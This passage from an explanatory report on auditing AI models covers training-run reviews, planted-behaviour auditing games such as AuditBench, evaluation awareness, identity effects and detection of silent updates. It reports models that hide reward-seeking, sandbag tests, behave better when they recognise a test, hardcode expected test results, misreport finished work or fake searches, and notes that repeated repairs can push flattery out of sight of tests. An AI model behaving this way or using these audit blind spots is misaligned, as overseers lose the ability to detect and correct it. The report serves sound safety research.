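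### Assessing the training run

The tools above are for examining a model after training, but its training record may show when a habit appeared and what the developer did about it. In July 2026 Apollo Research proposed that outsiders examine this record through training-run assessments. Apollo limited its argument to scheming, but the same records could also help explain flattery.

Suppose flattery appears in 10% of answers at the first checkpoint, 12% at the second, 35% at the third and 9% in the released model. An auditor who tested only the released model would see a mild problem. Testing all four would show that flattery rose sharply between the second and third checkpoints. The developer could run the auditor's tests and return the answers, or let the auditor query the checkpoints through an API. Apollo considers API access more useful because the auditor can follow up on surprising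 answers, but thinks developers should start by running auditors' tests right away.

The auditor could then look for the cause of the jump in the fine-tuning examples, training tasks and reward models used between those two checkpoints, and in the answers the model gave and their scores. A slight preference for agreement spread over hundreds of training tasks would be much harder to correct than one batch of gushing examples, which would be easy to remove. Apollo expects developers' staff to be under pressure to conclude that a problem is easy to fix, which is one of its reasons for wanting outsiders to look.

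Apollo suggests several ways for a developer to start sharing its training record without giving an auditor access to all of it. The developer could share only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints, or records from an old training run. It could also run the auditor's grading instructions on the data and return the scores, though an auditor who sees only scores may not notice what the instructions missed. Even with full access, knowing when a behaviour appeared does not prove what caused it, so the developer would still need to retrain from the second checkpoint without the suspect data. OpenAI had this kind of record when it traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward.

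Apollo's third proposal is a review of the developer's decisions. Whenever staff changed the training, they would record the change and what prompted it. An entry such as "flattery rose, so we added 5,000 blunt answers" would explain the fall from 35% to 9%. Apollo thinks developers would find this log easier to share than their data. Its value depends on staff recording the fixes that failed as well as the one that worked.

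### When repairs hide the cause

A developer that notices flattery during training can correct the reward and restart from a checkpoint saved before the problem began. Or it can leave the reward unchanged and add examples of frank criticism until flattery stops appearing in the developer's tests. With the second approach, the model may learn to criticise business plans but continue to flatter people about their poems.

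Repeating such repairs makes a hidden problem more likely. Suppose each repair has a 20% chance of removing the flattery, a 10% chance of only moving it to situations that the test does not cover, and a 70% chance of leaving it visible. After one repair, there is a 10% chance of hidden flattery. If the developer keeps going until the test finds nothing, the chance is

10% / (10% + 20%) = 33%

The final test result is clean either way. Each repair may have been reasonable and made without any intent to hide anything, but Apollo argues that together the repairs work like training against the test, even if no single one does.

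Apollo worries most about repairs to a model's written reasoning. For example, an assistant might write in its reasoning that the user seems attached to a plan, so praise will score well. The developer could then train it on examples of nicer reasoning. If training still rewards praise, the assistant may keep flattering users but stop writing down why, and an auditor would lose the clearest evidence of the cause. A log of repairs would at least show that this evidence once existed.

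Apollo says that much of this is uncertain. It thinks scheming is likely to be easier to detect during training than in the finished model, but is very unsure. Nobody has yet seen a model become a schemer in real training, so even an auditor with perfect access would not know exactly what to test for. There is also no agreed way to measure how much pressure a series of repairs has put on a model, or to decide how much is too much. Outsiders can hardly show that the method works without access to developers' most sensitive records, which developers have little reason to share until the method is proven.

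Flattery may be a better subject for the first trials than scheming. It is common, auditors can already measure it, and developers have old training runs in which it rose and fell. Developers could redo parts of that training to check whether an auditor working from the records had found the right cause.

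## How well audits find behaviours planted on purpose

When an audit finds nothing, either the model has no hidden tendency or the auditor missed it. To judge which is more likely, the auditor needs to know how often the method finds a tendency that is really there. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a probability h that a model has a hidden tendency, and the audit finds a share s of such tendencies. If the audit never reports a tendency that the model lacks, then after a clean result

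P(hidden tendency) = h(1 − s) / [h(1 − s) + (1 − h)]

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden tendency. A clean audit lowers that chance to 9% if the audit detects such tendencies 90% of the time, but only to 47% if it detects them 10% of the time. Researchers can't measure this detection rate on commercial models, because nobody has a complete list of those models' tendencies. They therefore plant a behaviour in a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditors find it. Researchers call this kind of model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

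### The auditing game of 2025

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams of researchers a model with planted behaviours. To make the model, Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these biases as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and kept the other five back as a test. The finished model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit. The 52 behaviours are connected only by the belief that reward models score them highly, so this was good evidence that the model had learned to seek high scores in general. Marks and colleagues also trained it never to admit that it was seeking them.

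The teams did not know how the model had been trained. Three of them received a representative sample of its training data as well as the model. After a period of open investigation, the organisers showed every team one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause.

Three teams identified the planted behaviour. They had asked the model to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy), written the opening words of its answers, and studied its internal activity with sparse autoencoders. The breakthrough came when they found a very small part of the training data that described reward models' biases. They could then read the full list or ask the model what it knew about these biases. In the best-performing team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes.

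Only the team without the training data failed. This alone is weak evidence that the data mattered, because if one of the four teams was bound to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a 25% chance that it would be that one. The way the other three succeeded is better evidence. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single experiment, and points out that there may be no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with a real model.

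The game also tested whether looking inside a model helps. The fastest team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One of them was most active on the documents about reward models. An ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, found the same documents equally well with the same sentence. Both the sentence and the documents are about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so no hidden knowledge was needed to connect them, though the team had seemed to extract some from the model.

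The sparse autoencoder worked better than search when the starting point was a symptom, such as the model's chocolate omelette recipe. Searching with that recipe as the query returns other recipes. But some of the features active while the model was writing it were for reward-model biases, and the researchers showed, by switching these features on and off, that they caused the model to add chocolate.

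Later tools have found many of the individual biases, but not always what connects them. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words that fine-tuning has made more likely. For a model with the 52 biases, its top results included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that appears in one of the biases) and "AI", which hints at the common theme. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained a small add-on that makes a model describe the habits it has learned. On a replica of Anthropic's model, 100 questions revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the add-on and two without it. None of the model's answers mentioned seeking high reward scores, so a developer who had only those answers could correct the 16 habits without removing their cause.

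Another game, at the UK AI Security Institute, was harder for the auditors. One team trained models to do worse on tests than they could, which researchers call sandbagging, and another team tried to identify those models. None of the ten detection methods worked reliably. Shenoy and colleagues later applied their add-on to two of the sandbagging models. With the add-on, these models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, but comparable models that were not sandbagging also did so in 15.8%. The descriptions were therefore useful evidence of sandbagging, but not enough to diagnose it clearly.

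### AuditBench

AuditBench, a set of test models that Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, was built to measure a success rate, which four teams and one model cannot provide. Its 56 models cover 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a particular subject, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. One model becomes increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

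All the models started as Llama 3.3 70B and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The team planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways, which makes four versions of each behaviour. Half of the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents about invented evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. To prevent confessions, the team trained some models only on answers that did not reveal the behaviour. It trained the others with a method called KTO, which also uses the model's earlier confessions as examples of what to avoid.

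The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write system prompts for the audited model and converse with it, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to at most ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The team ran each configuration 16 times on every audited model, for a total of 896 audits each.

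| What the agent could use | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and messages the model writes as the user, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and answers whose opening words the auditor chooses, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three tools, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
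| Chat and summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of replying to a user. The helper writes up to 100 varied openings and returns the results together. Without the helper, none of the three tools worked better than ordinary chat, so most of the gain seems to have come from using the tools systematically.

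Much of the 58.0% also comes from the models that learned from documents. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of audits of those with the weaker training against confession, and in 82.6% of audits of those with KTO. These figures imply a success rate of only about 31% on the models that learned from conversations. A model trained on reports about PRISM-4 may well write another such report when given a suitable opening, but there is no reason to expect this from an assistant with an ordinary training history.

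The hardest models to audit were those that learned their behaviour from conversations and were then trained with KTO. Averaged over all configurations, the agent found the behaviour in 22.2% of audits of these models, compared with 51.3% for the easiest group. On the hardest models, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with ordinary chat, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that work on a model's internals raised the success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, on average, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained with KTO.

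The average for ordinary chat also combines very different success rates for different behaviours. The agent reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to create an emotional bond, and it found a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 audits. If it found the first three every time, its average success rate for the other ten behaviours must have been only about 10%.

These figures come from the latest version of the paper. Sheshadri and colleagues gave a success rate of about 37% for ordinary chat in a March 2026 blog post. They later scanned the agent's conversations for behaviour they had not planted, and found that many KTO models sometimes continued past the end of an answer and invented the user's reply. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The team corrected the data, retrained the models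 and repeated the experiments. In the worst model, the share of answers with an invented reply fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

### Why useful evidence goes to waste

AuditBench also checked each tool's output directly, without an agent. Tools often produced good evidence of the planted behaviour that the agent failed to turn into a correct guess. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

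In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. On the behaviours that text completion reliably reveals with a helper, the agent working alone succeeded only about 15% of the time.

Other tools distracted the agent from better ideas. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model roughly one-third as often as it did with ordinary chat. Half of these audits went on to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the agent almost never raised otherwise. The agent found deference to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but found the concern for animals in only 37, down from 60. Steering the models towards honesty did more harm, because the agent spent its time investigating their false confessions.

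The agent also sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model, when given an impossible problem, writes programs that contain the expected test results and presents them as real solutions. A sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about code and puzzles when it needed to set an impossible problem to see the behaviour. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic over a conversation, but the agent reported sycophancy.

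Clues were more useful when the agent could bring out the behaviour just by asking about their subject. For example, one model is sceptical of AI regulation whenever someone mentions a specific law. In the easiest version of that model, the agent found this scepticism in one of 16 audits with ordinary chat, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It found it in 15 using text completion with a helper, without access to the model's internals.

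Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a more capable agent might make better use of the evidence, so the gap partly reflects this auditor's ability. The gap still matters to anyone choosing tools, because a demonstration by researchers who already know the answer does not show whether an auditor without that knowledge would have recognised the clue.

### What a success rate with ten guesses means

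In 58.0% of audits, at least one of the agent's guesses was right, and it could make up to ten. The share of individual guesses that were right could be much lower. If the agent always made ten guesses and each successful audit contained one correct guess, 94% of the guesses were wrong. The 58.0% also can't be used to work out how often the agent would be right if it had to name a single behaviour. That would be 58% of audits if the correct guess was always the one it believed most, but about 6% if its confidence was no guide at all.

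Unlike an auditor of a commercial model, the agent also knew that the model had a planted behaviour, because its instructions said so and told it to keep looking. It never had to decide whether a model was normal, so its success rate doesn't measure how often it raises false alarms. Running the same agent with the same instructions on the original Llama model would show how many plausible faults it reports when nobody has planted any.

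Some guesses could be right by luck. Suppose someone who had never spoken to the models submitted the same ten common worries about AI for each one, including flattery and self-promotion. If the list matched four of the 14 behaviours, it would score 29%, not far below the 35.5% the agent scored with ordinary chat. A real list might do worse because the judge rejected vague guesses, but scoring one would show how much of the agent's result came from investigation.

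Ten guesses are reasonable if the auditor treats them as leads. Testing a guess on new prompts takes much less work than finding it, and a developer would gladly check ten leads to find one serious fault, but a journalist could not publish all ten. The 58.0% can serve as s in the formula for a clean result only if these tests confirm every correct guess and reject every wrong one. A clean audit would then lower a 50% suspicion to 30%.

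This way of scoring is also generous to tools that raise many false suspicions. With the add-on that makes models describe their habits, Shenoy and colleagues reached 59% on the earlier version of AuditBench, the best result at the time. They also report a high rate of false positives: on models without the behaviours used to train the add-on, it tended to produce descriptions of those behaviours anyway. A wrong description costs nothing in the benchmark as long as another of the ten guesses is right. (The 59% does not show that the add-on beats text completion's 58.0%, since the team had not yet corrected the models.)

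### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

The main objection to these tests is that planted behaviours are too easy to find. Each is narrow and among the last things the model learned. In half of AuditBench's models, the training text describes the behaviour. A tendency from ordinary post-training may have built up over several stages, from data that never mentions it, and may be spread much more thinly through the model. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that these differences could make their models easier to audit than real ones.

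In other ways the planted behaviours are harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench team trained its models to deny them, whereas nobody trained GPT-4o to hide its flattery, and users noticed it within days. Many natural tendencies also appear often in ordinary conversation. AuditBench therefore better represents a rare tendency that a model conceals than an obvious one that nobody has yet measured.

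Experiments can test the objection by planting the same behaviour in different ways. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each behaviour with seven methods and adjusted the training so that nearly all the models given a behaviour showed it about equally often. For the most realistic method, they altered part of OLMo 2's original preference-training data and reran that stage of training. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41% of the time on average across all the methods, but only 11% of the time in models trained with the most realistic one.

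Copying a behaviour from one model to another also made it hard to detect. When the team fine-tuned a fresh model from a different family on a planted model's answers, the oracles' success rate averaged 16%. Developers often train new models on the answers of older ones, as OpenAI did while its models were acquiring the goblin habit, so this method may be closer to how commercial models acquire some of their behaviours.

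A seemingly more realistic training setup does not always make a behaviour harder to find. In earlier work, diluting the training data with unrelated text removed most of the traces of fine-tuning. Here it lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of the methods also changed from one behaviour to the next. The models had about a billion weights, far fewer than any leading assistant, and the researchers altered only one stage of post-training. But the results varied enough that a tool's score on models whose behaviours were all planted in the same way does little to predict how it will do on others.

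Careless planting can also make an audit harder by damaging the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 small models that follow a secret rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. Their makers had trained them to answer only yes or no, and they gave no reasons when an auditor asked because they had partly lost the ability to talk. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 with a gentler method. The models that regained the most general ability were also those whose rules became easier to find with the logit lens, which translates a layer's activity directly into words. In 19 of the cake, food and submarine models, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

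AuditBench's models are in better condition. Three that the team checked after correcting the data kept, on average, 95.4% of the original model's ability to follow instructions, though they sometimes went off topic or invented facts. However, their planted behaviours may be weak. Kane and colleagues screened AuditBench's smaller Qwen models for how clearly they showed their planted behaviour, and went on to use only seven. If a behaviour barely appears, an auditor's failure to find it is only weak evidence that the auditor is poor.

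### Habits that nobody planted

Some researchers avoid the problem by testing their methods on habits that models acquired in ordinary training. Political censorship in Chinese models is convenient for this because outsiders know the facts the models leave out. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* used 90 questions on 12 subjects, chosen because Alibaba's Qwen3 32B often answered them falsely. It counted how many of more than 1,500 facts each method brought out.

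Text completion, the best tool on AuditBench, was among the best here too. It also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Letting the model write the user's messages made both Qwen models' answers less honest than ordinary questions did, although this method had come second on AuditBench and had produced revealing questions from Anthropic's model. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen model on examples of honesty unrelated to China raised the share of facts it revealed across ten answers to each question from 26% to 73%.

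This is encouraging for text completion, but the test was easier than a real audit because the researchers knew which subjects the models censored. In their opening text, they even introduced a "censored Chinese AI" and then asked for the words of an unbiased one. The study shows that these methods can extract what a model withholds once an auditor suspects it, but not that they would have led the auditor to suspect censorship in the first place.

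The same limit applies to the fine-tuning test by Kane and colleagues. They also tried it on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which tends to produce distressed-sounding answers after several turns of conversation. Updating 15–25% of the trainable weights was enough to make it sound as distressed as updating all of them did. For similar models from Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI without this tendency, it took updating a larger share of the weights.

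Two studies found behaviours that nobody had planted, without knowing in advance what to look for. The search tool built by Murray and colleagues exposed odd failures in leading commercial models, and a companion tool traces failures to particular batches of post-training data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied OLMo 2, whose developers publish the training data and checkpoints, and used patterns in the model's internal activity to link behaviours to training examples. It found that preference training had gradually created a weakness. The 32-billion-parameter version refused nearly all harmful requests on their own, but complied with 25% when they were accompanied by distracting material. In OLMo 3, the method pointed to harmful role-play, and a test confirmed that preference training had raised compliance with such requests from 39.3% to 70.0%.

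These are real discoveries, but researchers cannot calculate a success rate from them because nobody knows how many other habits the same models have. When researchers plant a behaviour themselves, they can count the audits that miss it as well as those that find it.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for training data that looks ordinary but gives a model one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. The team kept 6,575 datasets, most of them containing about 150 examples. They measured what each dataset does to a model, so an audit's findings can be checked against known results, but the training text does not describe the behaviour as AuditBench's documents do.

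Reading such data is much less helpful than it was in the 2025 game. On 64 of the datasets, machine learning researchers predicted the side effect correctly in 63% of trials, against 50% for guessing. A leading language model reached 86%. The search favoured data whose effects are hard to predict, so people may do better on an average dataset. But the problem also occurs in practice. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset about business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After the model's release, it turned out that the dataset had made the model less honest.

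## Whether an audit's findings hold in ordinary use

A behavioural audit measures how a model behaves with the auditor and draws conclusions about how it behaves with everyone else. This assumes that the model behaves the same way with the auditor as with other users, and that those users get the same system the auditor tested. Either assumption can be false even if the auditor makes no mistakes.

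### Who the model thinks it is talking to

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, passes the user's email address to the model if the user has logged in with an Anthropic account. A safety researcher who audits Claude this way therefore tells the model who they are. In August 2026 Transluce published a study in which Zhong and colleagues tested whether this matters.

They gave Claude 280 user identities in four groups of 70. One group was well-known people in AI, including 23 safety researchers. Another had the same employers but invented names, to separate the effect of a famous name from that of a famous employer. The rest were celebrities from outside AI, such as actors and athletes, and invented members of the American public, who served as the baseline. In Claude Code, each identity consisted of an email address and a short memory file with a name and a job. For each one, Claude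 did about 100 items of four tasks:

- It decided what to do in a dilemma, such as whether to give a food-bank voucher to a starving person who was not on the list, and then stated its confidence that it would really act that way.
- It estimated its chance of solving very hard exam questions.
- It graded an AI assistant's answers out of 10.
- It responded to requests that might be harmful, such as how to create a convincing hoax "for educational purposes".

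The average differences were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 percentage points less confident of solving the exam questions. It graded answers 0.11 points lower. It was also more likely to reason before answering, by 4 percentage points when stating its confidence in the dilemmas and by 10 on the borderline requests. It refused about as often as with anyone else. With invented people at the same employers, the shifts were in the same direction but smaller.

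A few people produced much larger shifts. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own stated actions fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for the general public. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion. It was 14 points more likely to be suspicious of such requests when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. When the team ranked all 280 identities by the size of their effect, eight of the top ten were safety researchers.

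The suspicion figures are less certain than the confidence figures. Chance alone typically moves a suspicion rate based on 100 requests by about 2.8 points. Askell's rate fell by 11 points when Claude saw an email address she had published. It fell by only 3.3 points, which could easily be chance, when Claude saw an address the team had constructed from her employer's name.

The team compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families, using two of the tasks and a plain system prompt instead of Claude Code. Twenty-two models were less confident with her, 16 of them by a statistically significant margin, and none were significantly more confident. When the team ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, safety researchers again made up most of the top ten, but Askell came 45th. The largest effect came from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the second largest from an invented person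 with an address at Redwood Research. An auditor therefore can't assume that the names that affect one model will affect another.

Most newer models mention the user's identity less often in their written reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, even though their answers still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, was an exception. Some of the decline may be due to companies often releasing only a summary of a closed model's reasoning, but mentions also became less common in GLM and DeepSeek models, which have open weights. When the team switched off Sonnet 5's reasoning, the average loss of confidence with well-known AI figures was still about 80% as large, so reading the reasoning would not have been enough to find it.

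Zhong and colleagues found no obvious harm in the situations they tested, and no evidence that anyone they named had sought special treatment. They think the behaviour is almost certainly an unintended result of training. They mostly measured answers to fixed questions, not performance in critical work. They also chose tasks and Claude models that had shown an effect in a pilot. Other tasks showed no effect, including one in which Claude judged whether a model had cheated, so identity may matter less when a question has a clear answer.

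For most audits, a shift of a point or two is a small error compared with the effect of rewording a question. The study is more troubling for the many audits that use invented users at invented companies, because they could miss behaviour that a model shows only with real, prominent people. An auditor can check for this by sending paired prompts under several identities, including real ones.

### Tests that models recognise

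A model may also show evaluation awareness, meaning that it notices it is being tested, whoever runs the test. In September 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to this recognition, misbehaviour increased in some cases, although the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic could not rule out that awareness had contributed to the model's low rates of deception.

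Most tests are easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own conversations came from tests. It said yes for 99–100% of the records from every group of traditional tests and for about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations. These figures measure whether the model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the possibility while doing a task. In its reasoning during the tests, it mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 27% of runs designed to reveal scheming, 1.2% of those designed to reveal cheating, and none of those testing ability.

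Counting such mentions gives only a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance from the internal activity of each of six models. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 says that the model's awareness of tests is significant and "not always verbalized". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies silent recognition using a model that marks each prompt it recognises as a test but rarely mentions the test in its reasoning.

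Trends in stated awareness depend on the test. Zhong and colleagues saw it fall in newer models on their short questions, whereas Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 reports significantly more of it in that model than in earlier ones. OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to its system card, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

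Evaluation awareness makes a clean result less reassuring. Suppose an audit would find 90% of hidden tendencies in a model that behaved the same way in tests as in use. If half of those tendencies never appear in a test the model recognises, the audit finds only 45%. A clean result then lowers a 50% suspicion to about 35%, rather than 9%. The actual share of tendencies that stay hidden in this way is unknown, and it may be high enough to make an audit pointless. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

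Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six respected them less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

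This seems to have happened because the models often misjudged the purpose of the test. When they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which would make ignoring a warning look like the right answer, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time. In an experiment, telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered it substantially. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and the sample was small, with six models from one company. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reports that the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them.

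Other studies have found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1%. An auditor who finds that a model recognised a test therefore has reason to doubt the result, but can't tell from that alone whether it is too good, too bad or about right.

### When users get a different system

Even a model that treated everyone alike would behave differently in different products. For example, people noticed Grok 4 searching for Elon Musk's opinions in the consumer app, not through the API. Memory can also affect a model's behaviour, as it sometimes affected GPT-4o's flattery, and an auditor who starts every conversation afresh would miss this.

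Many tests also leave out tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A model that can only talk has no opportunity to delete a file or misreport whether it ran a program.

Language can also change the result, as it did with Kimi K2 Thinking's political answers. Zhong and colleagues cite a study in which Claude expressed different values in different languages, emphasising rigour more in English than in Hindi. Conversation length matters too, because some habits, such as giving up a correct answer when the user objects, can appear only after the first reply.

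These differences combine into 120 configurations (2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 3) if an assistant's usual system prompt, memory and tools can each be present or absent, and it is used in five languages and at three conversation lengths. An auditor who can't test them all can vary the features at random, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, but could still miss a behaviour that depends on a combination of features, such as memory and Hindi.

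### Detecting a silent update

The system may also change after the audit, sometimes without the developer's knowledge. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. The paper's method, B3IT, lets an outsider detect a change in the model behind an API from its output alone.

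It relies on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. If a model gives two possible next tokens the scores z_A and z_B, then at temperature T

odds of A over B = exp((z_A − z_B) / T)

If two tokens, A and B, have equal scores, each appears half the time at any temperature above zero. If a small update then raises A's score by 0.05, A's share at a temperature of 1 rises only to 51%, which would take thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99%. A prompt on which two tokens tie is therefore very sensitive to small updates if the temperature is low enough.

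To find such prompts, the team sends many short random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different first tokens. Exact ties between tokens should almost never occur, but rounding and small variations in the computation make them common. The team found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 commercial services. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then later requests three more answers to each and compares them with the first 50. If the model has not changed and both tokens are equally likely, the three new answers to a given prompt will be identical to each other 25% of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks.

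Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. Hourly checks would cost an average of 52 cents per service per year, so an auditor could afford to run them throughout an audit and after it.

An alarm means only that something has changed, possibly the weights, the system prompt or the hardware. The auditor still has to repeat part of the audit to learn whether the model behaves differently. The method also failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, and it requires setting the temperature, which consumer apps do not normally allow.

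The alternatives also have limits. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that can detect a single step of fine-tuning from token probabilities, but only 23% of the services it checked provide those probabilities. *You've Changed* (2025) compares features such as word counts in ordinary text from two dates. That might work on answers saved from an app, but the paper leaves chat models for future work.

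### Sampling real use

Auditors could avoid many of these problems by examining what a model does with real users. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors cannot rely on test environments alone and must find a way to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study of user awareness, objects that examining random conversations "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Krywko reported both views in September 2026 in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

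The figures on how easily models recognise tests support Chiodo. Real conversations also come with the real system prompt, memory and tools, so they are the best evidence of how often a tendency affects users. But by the time a tendency appears in them, it has already affected someone. The user-awareness study supports Steinhardt. The researchers invented a situation to find out how Claude treats the 70 well-known AI figures. A random sample of conversations would almost never reveal this, because it would include hardly any with those people.

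To predict how an unreleased model will behave in ordinary use, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take real conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write another. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts.

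This partly answers Steinhardt, because it can reveal a new problem before release. In a retrospective test, it showed that GPT-5.1 had begun using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. But the team predicted that GPT-5.4 would do the same in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. A simulation of a million conversations would also probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. When the model being tested uses tools, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the situation is artificial.

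Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can make the same kind of prediction from WildChat, the public collection. In Williams's tests, predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to work with tools, such as misrepresenting whether a task is finished. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and two thirds of those in their sample have at most two user messages. An outside auditor can therefore use WildChat to estimate roughly how often a new model misbehaves in ordinary chat, but not how often it misreports its work as an agent.

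## What access auditors get and what they lack

Outside auditors lack access to many things, including developers' private conversations. Charnock and colleagues divide what an auditor needs into access to the model, information about it, and time. For example, an auditor who suspects that an assistant flatters its users has to question it under suitable conditions. It also helps to know how the developer rewarded the assistant's answers and what the developer's own tests found. Following up a surprising answer can take days.

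More of one resource can sometimes make up for a shortage of another. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a certain question 2% of the time. An auditor who can only read its answers needs about 3,000 of them to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point. If the interface also gives the probability of each possible next token, a single request is enough. But a detailed account of the training data helps little if the auditor has only two days to read it. Some hidden triggers would also be very hard to find by questioning a model, even with its whole training dataset.

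### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine access, information and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, with the model's full written reasoning. Earlier checkpoints, versions without safety training, and the option of switching off filters | System prompt, tools, subjects covered in training, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
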